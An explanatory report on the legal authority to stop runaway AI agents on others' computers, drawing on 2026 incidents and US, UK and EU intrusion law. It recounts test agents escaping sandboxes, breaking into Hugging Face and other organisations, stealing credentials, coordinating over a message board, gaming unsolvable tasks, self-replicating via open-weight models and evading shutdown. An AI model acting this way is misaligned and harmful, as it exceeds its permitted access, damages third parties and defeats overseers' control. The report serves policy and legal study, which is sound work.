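# Legal authority to stop a runaway AI agent running on other people's computers

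## What has to be stopped, and who controls each part

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as running commands, logging in to services or moving files. Some agents can also find and exploit security flaws. If one of them breaks into other people's computers and keeps running there, stopping it is partly a legal problem, because the machines, accounts and networks it depends on have different owners, often in different countries. Each owner can usually switch off its own part, but no company, court or government has a general right to switch off all of them.

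A runaway agent is one that acts outside what its developer or operator intended and beyond their effective control. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Neither company had intended this.

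Policy writers usually use the term "loss of control", but they don't all define it the same way. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research institute RAND, apply it where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts a narrower definition from the International AI Safety Report, under which the system operates outside anyone's control. RAND's definition, unlike the narrower one, can cover a system that the developer could still stop with one command but whose behavior nobody there has noticed. It fits the legal question better because most disputes about who may act arise while someone can still stop the system. That may not be possible for long, as Somani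 and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Gruetzemacher adds that very little work covers what to do once a system has already escaped.

### The parts that keep an agent running

A language model by itself only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by adding software that runs a loop. The software sends the model a description of the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns text, including commands. The software executes the commands, adds the results to the record and sends everything back. An agent may repeat this loop thousands of times.

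Running the trained model, which engineers call inference, requires suitable hardware and a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has both can run it. If inference stops, the agent's loop halts at the next step, but this doesn't undo what the agent has already done. A program it left on someone's machine keeps running, and a password it copied still works.

The software is small by comparison. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes OpenClaw-type agents, which consist of a few text files and an open-source program that calls a model. Copying such an agent to a new machine means copying those files. The software also does not have to keep using the model it started with. Collins (2026) reports in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* that the security lab Irregular saw agents switch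 to a different model without human instruction.

An agent that gets into outside systems also starts using computers and accounts that belong to strangers. A compromised host is a computer that an intruder uses without its owner's permission to run commands, store data or relay traffic so that an attack appears to come from somewhere else. Borrowed accounts and credentials (passwords, and the digital keys that programs use in place of passwords) give the agent direct access to services. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents also reached the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, which rents out computing power, and a user's account on another service. Unplugging a compromised host doesn't end the agent's access to an account like that, because the agent can log in from elsewhere.

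Another part is the command server, the machine or account through which compromised hosts receive instructions and return results. The agents in the Axios story used an improvised message board for this, and a shared document or an ordinary storage account could also work.

### Three arrangements

The same parts can sit in different hands, and most of the legal answers depend on where inference happens.

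In arrangement A, the model runs on servers that the developer owns or rents, and sends commands from there to compromised outside machines. This has happened several times. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model behind that intrusion as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so presumably nobody outside OpenAI could have stopped the inference. In other cases, an outside company also had some control. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* recounts that Irregular, the outside evaluator in Anthropic's three cases and a further OpenAI case, had given the models internet access by mistake. Irregular could probably have cut that access without asking either developer. But someone has to notice the problem first, and in all the cases that Transformer compares, detection took at least several days,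 and in some it took weeks or months.

In arrangement B, the agent's software runs on outside machines and calls a model over the internet through stolen or purchased access. To the company serving the model, the agent looks like one of its many customers. People have already run attacks in roughly this way. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which agents did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 targets. Humans directed that campaign, and there is no public report of a runaway agent sustaining itself on this kind of access, though everything it would need is for sale. *Personality self-replicators* argues that such agents would spread more easily than weights and could be as hard to shut down as computer viruses, but that they are unlikely to threaten human existence. They are vulnerable because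 they depend on a supplier, which can close the account once it identifies it, although Irregular's observation suggests that an agent might then move to another model.

Arrangement C has no supplier, because the agent runs from copied weights on outside hardware. Each machine that holds a copy and can run it is a complete agent. So far this has happened only in experiments, including several in 2026. In May the safety group Palisade Research had models break into computers, copy themselves and attack again from the copies. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) reported this as the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* gives a success rate of about 5 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4 in May 2025 and 81 percent for its Opus 4.6.

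Those two figures need a qualification because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models installed a different model, Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. They could not reach their own weights, which stay on company servers. Only the open-weight models, including Qwen, literally copied themselves. Still, the substitution shows how arrangement A could turn into arrangement C. A developer might shut down its own model in time and find that the model had already set up another company's model on someone else's computer.

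*Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, June 2026) describes a prototype worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It ran open-weight models on the computers it had compromised, so no commercial AI company could have refused it service.

Some security specialists were unimpressed. Jamieson O'Reilly, who specialises in offensive cybersecurity, told The Guardian that Palisade's test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases" and that even moderate monitoring in a real company could change the outcome, as relayed in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes of weights across a monitored network would generate a lot of suspicious traffic, and that the largest models need hardware that few victims own.

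The size objection is a good one for the strongest models but weaker for small ones, which Anthropic's red team studied next. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that models with 30 billion parameters (individual weights) or fewer could already do many of the separate steps of replication, on devices as modest as television boxes. They made mistakes when they had to combine the steps. A stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

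Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, reports that the team networked 15 television boxes, at about $55 each, and split a model with 26 billion parameters between them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, or roughly a thousand words an hour. In a separate test, GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four trials out of five, but the devices had an access port with no authentication, and the team treats the result as an upper bound. "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", the paper states. Arrangement C therefore remains hypothetical outside the laboratory, though perhaps not for long, and its early forms would probably be slow and not very clever.

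The table sets out who is technically able to switch off each part.

| Part | A: model on the developer's servers | B: model called through stolen or purchased access | C: copied weights on outside hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | The developer | The company serving the model, once it identifies the account | The owner or hosting provider of each machine running a copy |
| Software that carries out actions | The developer, or an outside evaluator running the agent | The owner or hosting provider of each machine it runs on | The owner or hosting provider of each machine it runs on |
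| Compromised hosts | Each owner; the hosting or network provider can disconnect them | The same | The same |
| Borrowed accounts and credentials | The service that issued them; often the account holder | The same, plus the model company for access to the model | The same as in A |
| Command servers | The developer, if its own systems do this job; otherwise the provider of the machine or account | The provider of the machine or account | The provider of the machine or account, if the copies use one at all |

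Under A, a single known party holds a switch that halts the agent everywhere. Under B, such a switch exists, but someone has to find it. Under C, there is "no centralized point to shut off", as Zhou and Freeman put it. Cutting the electricity would stop inference in all three cases if someone knew which buildings to disconnect.

A person who is able to switch something off may still need legal permission to do so. For example, a security researcher who can see an agent's program on a stranger's computer may well have the skill to delete it, but in most countries would risk breaking the law by doing so.

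### The botnet comparison

The closest thing courts and police have dealt with is the botnet, a group of compromised computers under common remote control. Criminals typically infect thousands of computers with the same program, then use them or rent them out to send spam, steal passwords or flood websites with traffic. The infected machines contact a command server for orders. Seizing, redirecting or disabling this command infrastructure, called a takedown, cuts the machines off from new orders but leaves them infected. Some botnets are harder to take down because they have no central server and pass orders from machine to machine. Remote removal goes further than a takedown because it involves entering the victims' machines to stop or delete the program.

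A runaway agent on other people's machines would look much like a botnet from outside. It would occupy computers whose owners had not agreed to it and often did not know about it. Two of the three organisations in the Anthropic cases had not noticed anything, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). The hosts would be in many jurisdictions, and in arrangements A and B they would depend on a channel that somebody could cut. Two decades of botnet cases are therefore useful precedent.

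The comparison with botnets fails in a few places. Botnet software mostly follows fixed instructions until its operator sends new ones, whereas an agent can change its behaviour during the takedown. In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, Ee, Rosen and colleagues list adaptive avoidance of shutdown among the tactics they expect from advanced agents of this kind. If investigators seize a command server on Monday and get their warrant for the hosts on Thursday, a botnet will probably sit idle for those three days, but an agent that still has access to inference might stay active.

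There may also be no criminal behind a runaway agent. Police who arrest a botnet's operator can sometimes get the passwords and end the operation, but a runaway agent has no operator who can call it off. The Morris worm of November 1988 is a partial precedent. It infected about a tenth of the computers then on the internet, and its author, a graduate student, had not meant it to spread as it did.

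The third difference helps the defenders. A botnet's operator hides, but the developer of a runaway agent may have a registered office where a court can send an order, logs of what the agent did, and engineers who understand it. This advantage is smaller under arrangement C, particularly if the weights came from a public download and the company that trained the model has no connection with the agent.

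### A running example: 300 machines

An invented case makes it easier to compare the different parties' powers. During a test, a developer's agent escapes onto the internet and compromises 300 hosts. Of these, 180 are in the United States, spread over seven of the 94 federal judicial districts (the territories of the federal trial courts). Another 70 are in Germany and 30 are in Japan. Nobody has located the remaining 20. The agent has also hijacked three cloud accounts belonging to ordinary customers, which it uses to send instructions to the hosts and collect the results.

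The case starts in arrangement A, where the developer can stop the inference. If it does, the agent stops issuing commands to all 300 hosts, including the 20 that nobody can find. The remaining work is to remove the intruder's programs from the 300 machines and restore access to three accounts whose owners may not be able to log in.

In the harder variant, the agent copied its weights out before anyone noticed, and an unknown number of the hosts can run them. Stopping the developer's servers then ends only one of several copies. Suppose the authorities in all three countries cleaned all 280 located machines. If the other 20 all held working copies, the agent would need just under four doublings to get back to 300. Zhou and Freeman put the doubling time of a small replicator at days. At three days per doubling, with nothing in its way, the agent would get there in less than two weeks.

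## The 2026 incidents: who stopped what, and when

OpenAI took more than a week to stop the best-documented runaway agents so far, even though the models were on its own servers (arrangement A). In July 2026 it was running ExploitGym, a test that an agent passes by breaking into practice software, on a network meant to keep the agents off the internet. Some of the tasks probably had no solution. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from that group. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found a route to the internet, guessed that Hugging Face held material about the test, and broke in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages and about 700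 taking part in the attack.

The table lists the main steps. The rights in the last column are inferred from who owned each system, because the companies mostly described what they did without giving a legal basis.

| Date (2026) | Who acted | Step | System, and by what right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Investigated an alert and let the test continue | OpenAI's network; ownership |
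| 5–6 July | OpenAI | Took a compromised internal server offline and rebuilt it | OpenAI's server; ownership |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | Cut the agents' access | Its own servers; ownership |
| During the response | Hugging Face | Retrieved the agents' logs from an outside launch point | A Modal customer's container; basis unclear |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | Told the police and the public | No permission needed |
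| 17 July | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face whether its data was safe | Hugging Face's service; customer relationship |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Began stopping the test after an alert | Its own servers; ownership |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI | Began preserving and removing the agents' files from an outside account | A user's account at "Organization 1"; presumably consent |
| 20 July | Both companies | Compared credentials and found the link | Their own evidence; consent |
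| 23–29 July | OpenAI | Shut down the research model and its relatives | Its own models and servers; ownership |

No court order or police operation appears in the sequence of events. According to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), Hugging Face had already called the FBI when OpenAI alerted it, but Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened an investigation.

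### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI could lawfully have stopped the agents at any point, and it had several warnings. On 12 May an agent left a note on an internal software package server, asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Other agents found the note and began to reply. On 26 May agents used the same server to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and some of the forbidden access.

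The alert of 27 June came from a security monitoring tool. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The responders advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the server, and the people repairing it found that agents had gained administrator control. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and, on 6 July, reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the package software.

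JFrog could not shut the software off, because OpenAI hosted its own copy. JFrog could only supply a fix, and the agents used a different, previously unreported flaw for their next escape. The release notes for a later version listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI (Willison, 2026).

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents reached an outside website, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server had come online.

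Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI discovered the agents' messages and shut the operation down in early July. But according to OpenAI, its on-call staff had identified the message board in June, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it, or did not see why it mattered, when they approved the repairs in July. So the staff who had the information were not the ones with the authority to act on it.

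### Hugging Face cuts the connection

According to OpenAI's chronology, the agents first extracted secrets from one of Hugging Face's production servers at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July and ran their first command there at 16:07. Some press reports date the intrusion earlier. Fortune dates the hack to 9 July, and the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that one agent was in the company's system for two and a half days before the attack. The discrepancy may come from Hugging Face's original wording, which it later corrected. According to the corrected figures in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the campaign began on 9 July and lasted about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face.

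It is less clear when Hugging Face noticed the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates detection to "earlier this week", which would mean Monday 13 July at the earliest. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would mean Saturday 11 July. Both could be true if an automated system flagged the attack at the weekend and people acted on it on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

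Hugging Face cut the agents' access on 13 July. It also closed the flaws they had used, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced stolen credentials. It needed nobody's permission for any of this. The agents had been passing instructions to the compromised servers through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform, so the company also owned part of their command channel. Botnet defenders rarely have this advantage, because the compromised hosts and the command server usually belong to different people.

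When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with other AI companies' commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked its requests, apparently because an investigator's questions looked like an attacker's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, and says it then completed in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

The agents may already have been slowing down before the cut. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, their daily actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July, a day before the cut. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July and could not explain why. If those runs had reached their limits, part of the attack ended without anyone deciding to stop it.

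### The launch point and the staging account

From 9 July, the agents also worked on Hugging Face from outside OpenAI's network. They used a container, an isolated environment for running software, that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. According to Modal, the customer had put its application on the open internet without a login and had designed it to run code submitted by anyone. Modal says the agents did not compromise its platform or affect other customers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Modal's technology chief confirmed the customer's involvement on 28 July, nearly three weeks after the agents first used the container.

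The customer could have switched the container off as its owner, and Modal could presumably have suspended it under its contract with the customer. Modal mentioned neither option in its statement. Shutting down the container would have taken away the agents' main launch point, although they had other ways to relay traffic.

Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that container, the launch point, during a "counter-intervention to stop the intrusion", according to the company's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. It used those logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. The quoted passage does not mention permission from Modal or its customer. Collecting the logs may not have involved breaking in, since the application ran code for anybody who sent it. But the container belonged to someone else, and this is the step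 in the case that comes closest to hack-back, in which a private party enters another's computer in response to an attack.

The second outside party is a file-storage service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The agents found one user's login details, which were already exposed online, and used the account from 9 to 13 July to store stolen credentials and attack files. OpenAI found no evidence of effects on Organization 1 beyond that account. The account holder could have ended the access by changing the exposed login, and Organization 1 could have suspended the account, if either had known.

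OpenAI later arranged what it calls a "controlled process" to preserve and remove the files. It does not say who authorised this, though the service or the account holder could have agreed to it. In a 28 July update, OpenAI (2026) counted four such accounts on four services in the Hugging Face incident. Agents used one as a relay, stored data in another and only read from the other two. The company said it was notifying the services' owners.

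### From a customer's question to a shutdown

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. Hugging Face later reported that it had found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. It is not known whether anyone at Hugging Face had noticed the name by 17 July. If someone had, one more question in that exchange might have revealed whose agents they were three days sooner.

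OpenAI finally acted after an attack on its own systems. At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, its monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on its research network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. In a separate run that day, agents using a different unreleased model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind, so stopping only the first model would not have been enough.

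On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials in the files preserved from the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after an intrusion into its own systems. The same Organization 1 account appeared in Hugging Face's evidence, and the companies concluded that they were probably investigating one incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

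Accounts of the first contact differ. Reuters, citing Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people, dates it to around 20 July. OpenAI dates its customer enquiry to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the enquiry under 16 July, based on an OpenAI talk. Reuters' sources may have been counting only contact about the agents. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its story contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them. OpenAI's own report also gives two dates for the start of containment, 20 July in the introduction and the evening of 19 July in the event table.

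The shutdown took longer than stopping the test. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. OpenAI then blocked all runs of ExploitGym. By 23 July, staff reported that all work with the main research model's family had stopped and that its weights were locked down. But OpenAI says it stopped all training and inference related to the model on 25 July, which suggests that some use continued after 23 July. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

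| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First alert about ExploitGym agents (27 June) to OpenAI stopping the test (19 July) | 22 days |
| Internet access (8 July) to first intrusion at Hugging Face (11 July) | 3 days 5 hours |
| First intrusion to the last recovered action (13 July, 14:14) | 2 days 10 hours |
| Last recovered action to attribution (20 July) | About 7 days |
| First intrusion to OpenAI stopping the test | 8 days 13 hours |
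| First intrusion to the end of inference on the research model (25 July) | About 14 days |
| First intrusion to the shutdown of the last related version (29 July) | About 18 days |

Hugging Face, the victim, protected its own systems about six days before OpenAI, the developer, stopped the agents. In that time the agents could have attacked another company, and Hugging Face had no power to prevent it. Attribution came a day after OpenAI began stopping the test. OpenAI might have kept running the agents longer if they had not touched its own servers.

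### The other cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, agents broke into the systems of three real organisations. The agents had been attacking fictional companies in exercises run with Irregular, and Anthropic had told them they had no internet access. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the review began.

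Each of the three intrusions ended differently:

- In the first, four runs broke into one company and reached a database of real records. The model eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. Anthropic mentions no outside intervention, so the runs presumably just finished.
- In the second, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automated security removed it after about an hour, as the registry could do on its own service, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials taken from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
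- In the third, the model concluded that its target was real and stopped by itself.

Anthropic identified all three cases on Friday 24 July and notified the organisations on Monday, although it could not reach one of them at first. The earliest cases dated from April, so at least one victim's systems had been open to further misuse for about three months.

A Meta incident and a second OpenAI incident also happened in Irregular's test environment, according to Sibenco. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in the OpenAI incident, models broke into a real website with the same name as the exercise's fictional company. OpenAI had also paused an unreleased model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its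 models* (2026).

The fastest response came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, including an attempt to trick the maintainers of a public software project into accepting malicious code, which a maintainer refused. After an alert on the morning of 28 July, the institute ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour. It controlled those machines, so it could act without waiting for Anthropic or OpenAI, but it needed GitHub's help to remove what the agents had left there. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity had broken its terms of service. Even in this case, the agents had up to three days before anyone noticed.

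The Australian case took the longest to become public. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare and welfare payments. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) puts the delay before disclosure at three months. The news was out by 24 September, 98 days after the access, when Moon's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* (2026) reported it along with further cases that researchers had found. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the late notice unacceptable, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026), and a task force began investigating.

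Reports disagree on what the agent saw. *Australia’s Medicare AI incident exposes growing challenge of controlling autonomous agents* (Sandle, 2026) describes a non-public portal for Medicare statistics, while *Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?* (Ghoshal, 2026) refers to sensitive health and crime data. It is also unclear who, if anyone, stopped the agent, which may simply have finished its research.

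## What intrusion law forbids a would-be rescuer to do

Nearly everyone who stopped an agent in the 2026 incidents did so on their own systems. Entering a stranger's computer to stop one is legally different, because intrusion laws depend mainly on permission and an outsider trying to help usually has no more permission than the intruder had.

*Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a primer for the United States Congress, cites a Justice Department warning that victims of hacking may break federal, state or foreign law if they access or modify a computer they don't own or operate, whatever their motive. British courts have taken a similar view. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had tested the security of a tsunami appeal's website because he had donated through it and begun to suspect it was a fraud. The judge expressed regret and fined him £400.

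### Access and damage under the CFAA

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. Section 1030(a)(2) makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a protected computer "without authorization" or by exceeding one's authorized access.

Berris explains that each part of this offence is easy to satisfy. Courts treat any computer connected to the internet as protected, and the definition also covers foreign computers that affect American commerce. Reading something on the screen counts as obtaining information. Prosecutors must prove that the person meant to enter without permission, but not that they meant to steal or do harm.

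Section 1030(a)(5) covers damage, defined as any "impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. A person can commit this offence without logging in to anything, by sending a command that is meant to cause damage and does. Someone who enters without permission can be guilty even if the damage is accidental, provided it also causes a loss. A rescuer who crashed a server while trying to clean it could therefore be prosecuted for the crash as well as the entry.

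A first access offence normally carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the person acted for commercial advantage, which might include a security firm working for a paying client. Intentional damage carries up to ten years if it causes at least $5,000 of loss within a year, threatens public safety, or affects ten or more computers. If removing an intruder's program counts as damage, a volunteer who cleaned ten of the 300 hosts in the running example without permission could face the ten-year maximum.

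Owners can also sue for compensation, but usually only if they can show $5,000 of loss or a more serious harm, such as physical injury. A prosecutor may add up losses across many machines. If the 180 American owners each paid a technician $50 to check the rescuer's work, the total would be $9,000, but one owner with a $50 bill could not sue on that basis. Owners might also struggle to separate the cost of the rescue from the cost of the original intrusion, since they would have needed a technician anyway.

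### Who can give permission, and what Van Buren changed

The CFAA does not define authorisation. Courts generally look to the owner of the computer, but more than one party's permission may matter. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that once Facebook had told a company to stay out, the company needed Facebook's permission as well as that of Facebook's users. By that reasoning, the customers who hold the three cloud accounts the agent hijacked could probably authorise a rescuer to enter them, unless the cloud company objected.

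The Supreme Court first examined the statute closely in *Van Buren v. United States*. A Georgia police officer who was allowed to use a licence-plate database only for police work had searched it in return for money. On 3 June 2021 the Court ruled 6–3 that this was not a CFAA offence. According to the holding in SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, a person exceeds authorised access by getting into files, folders or databases that are off-limits to them. The majority compared the limits on access to gates, which are either up or down.

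*Van Buren* protects people who have permission to access a computer, even if they use that access for a bad purpose. It does not protect a rescuer who lacks permission, and its reasoning probably weakens the rescuer's case. If an officer's corrupt purpose did not make his access unauthorized, a rescuer's good purpose presumably does not make unpermitted access authorized.

Passwords count as gates, but the Court left open in a footnote whether contracts and policies do too. The status of cease-and-desist letters is also uncertain, according to the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*. Project DISCO, a technology policy blog, suggests that the footnote matters mostly for insiders. Outsiders have not agreed to any contract, so they would probably be liable only for crossing a technical barrier.

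It is unclear whether a rescuer may enter a computer through an opening that the agent itself made. The Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) that public websites have no barriers to access. The same may be true of the Modal customer's open container, which would help Hugging Face if anybody challenged the way it retrieved the agents' logs. But the owner of a compromised host has not chosen to let the public in. A federal court in Utah has also held that a jury could find access unauthorised even where nobody got past a password, because someone had guessed the addresses of web pages that were obviously meant to be private.

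Some lawyers think the law allows victims to do more than this. In a 2012 debate Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, argued that hacking back may not violate the CFAA, partly because the statute does not define authorisation and victims have rights in their stolen data. The law professor Orin Kerr replied that permission must come from the computer's owner. Federal courts have not settled the question, but Berris concludes that most persuasive authority supports Kerr. Baker's argument is in any case weak for a volunteer whose data is not on the machine.

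### The exemption for police and intelligence agencies

Section 1030(f) exempts "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by US federal, state and local law enforcement agencies and US intelligence agencies. The exemption does not itself authorise any activity, so the FBI still needs a warrant, the owner's consent or some other legal basis to enter a host. If it has one, the entry is not a CFAA offence.

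The list of exempt agencies does not include foreign police. It probably also excludes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian body that helps American organisations deal with intrusions, since that agency does neither police nor intelligence work. A company acting under the FBI's direction could argue that its work was the FBI's own activity, but sharing information with the FBI and then acting alone would not be enough. Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026), in *Cyber Offense*, advise companies not to launch technical attacks on an intruder's infrastructure without explicit government authorisation or a law enforcement partnership. They add that a company faces the same legal exposure if its own AI agent follows an intruder out of the company's network and into someone else's machine.

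### Reading the agent's traffic

A rescuer may want to monitor the agent's messages first. The Wiretap Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2511* (2021), makes it a crime to intentionally intercept electronic communications, punishable by up to five years in prison. Interception roughly means capturing the content of messages in transit, and other laws cover stored messages.

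Several exceptions help the people closest to the agent. A party to a communication may record it or let someone else do so. The owner of a compromised host can probably consent to the capture of commands addressed to that host, though it is less clear whether that consent covers traffic the agent only relays through it. A service provider may intercept what it needs to protect its own rights or property. Anyone may read messages on a system open to the public, which probably includes the public dataset that OpenAI's agents used to pass instructions.

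In October 2001 Congress added an exception for the communications of a "computer trespasser". It allows investigators to intercept them without a wiretap order under these conditions:

- The owner or operator of the computer authorises the interception.
- The person intercepting acts with government authority, as part of a lawful investigation.
- That person has reasonable grounds to believe that the messages are relevant.
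- The interception captures only messages to or from the trespasser.

A private researcher cannot use this exception on their own, and it may not fit AI agents well even when the police use it. The chapter *Wire and Electronic Communications Interception and Interception of Oral Communications* defines a trespasser as "a person" who accesses a protected computer without authorisation. An AI agent is not legally a person, so investigators would have to argue that the trespasser was the developer or whoever else was running the agent.

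That argument could cause a further problem, because the definition of a trespasser excludes anyone the owner knows has a contract for access to the computer. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer. If OpenAI counted as the trespasser, investigators might have lost the exception on 20 July, when Hugging Face learned that the agents were OpenAI's. The investigators would then have needed another legal basis, such as Hugging Face's consent as a party to the messages.

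### British and European law

The British *Computer Misuse Act 1990* reaches further than the CFAA in one respect. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function to gain access they know is unauthorised, even if they obtain no information. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or program, or is reckless about whether they will impair it. NCC Group, a security company that campaigns for reform, objects that the Act prohibits all unauthorised access, regardless of motive.

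The government announced in May 2026 that it would amend the Act, but its plans are narrow, according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. The new defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems by British nationals with a particular professional accreditation, which about 300 people hold. They would have to do the work personally and stop as soon as they found a flaw. Entering an attacker's infrastructure would remain a crime. Even the CyberUp Campaign, in *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, asks for a defence for good-faith work such as vulnerability research and threat intelligence, neither of which obviously includes cleaning other people's machines.

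In the European Union, Directive 2013/40 requires every member state except Denmark to criminalise intentional access to an information system "without right", at least where the person gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. It also covers serious interference with systems, interference with data, and interception. Conduct is "without right" unless the owner, another rights holder or national law permits it. A member state could therefore write a rule allowing defenders to act.

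Germany, where 70 of the 300 hosts are located, has separate offences for overcoming access protection, intercepting data, and deleting or altering data. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German Informatics Society, still called in August for changes to the law on people who find security flaws. British companies complain that their German rivals already operate under less restrictive rules.

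In practice, prosecutors may not charge a well-meaning rescuer. A British researcher who had accessed a criminal's network told The Record that a senior police officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. In the United States, the Justice Department has told its prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security research. That policy may not cover removing an agent, and it does not stop an owner from suing.

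### Consent, necessity and defence of property

The owner's consent is the only reliable defence, because access the owner has agreed to is not "without authorization". The consent has to cover what the rescuer does, so a rescuer who has permission only to inspect a computer may not delete files from it.

A rescuer who cannot reach the owner might rely on implied consent, since hardly anyone wants a runaway agent on their computer. The law accepts similar reasoning when a doctor treats an unconscious patient. But an owner who wants the agent gone may still not want a stranger to remove it, particularly if the machine runs medical equipment or holds evidence. English law provides a defence for physical damage if the person honestly believed the owner would have consented. Under the same statute, however, changing a computer's contents is not damage unless it physically harms the machine. The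 defence might therefore be open to a rescuer who physically destroyed the server, but not to one who only deleted a file from it.

Necessity excuses breaking the law to prevent a greater harm. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), California's highest court held that an official did not have to compensate the owner of a house he had blown up to stop a fire spreading through San Francisco. The case concerned a civil claim, although a rescuer might compare the fire to an agent that spreads from machine to machine. For federal crimes, the Supreme Court in *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001) called it an open question whether judges could recognise a necessity defence that Congress had not written into the statute.

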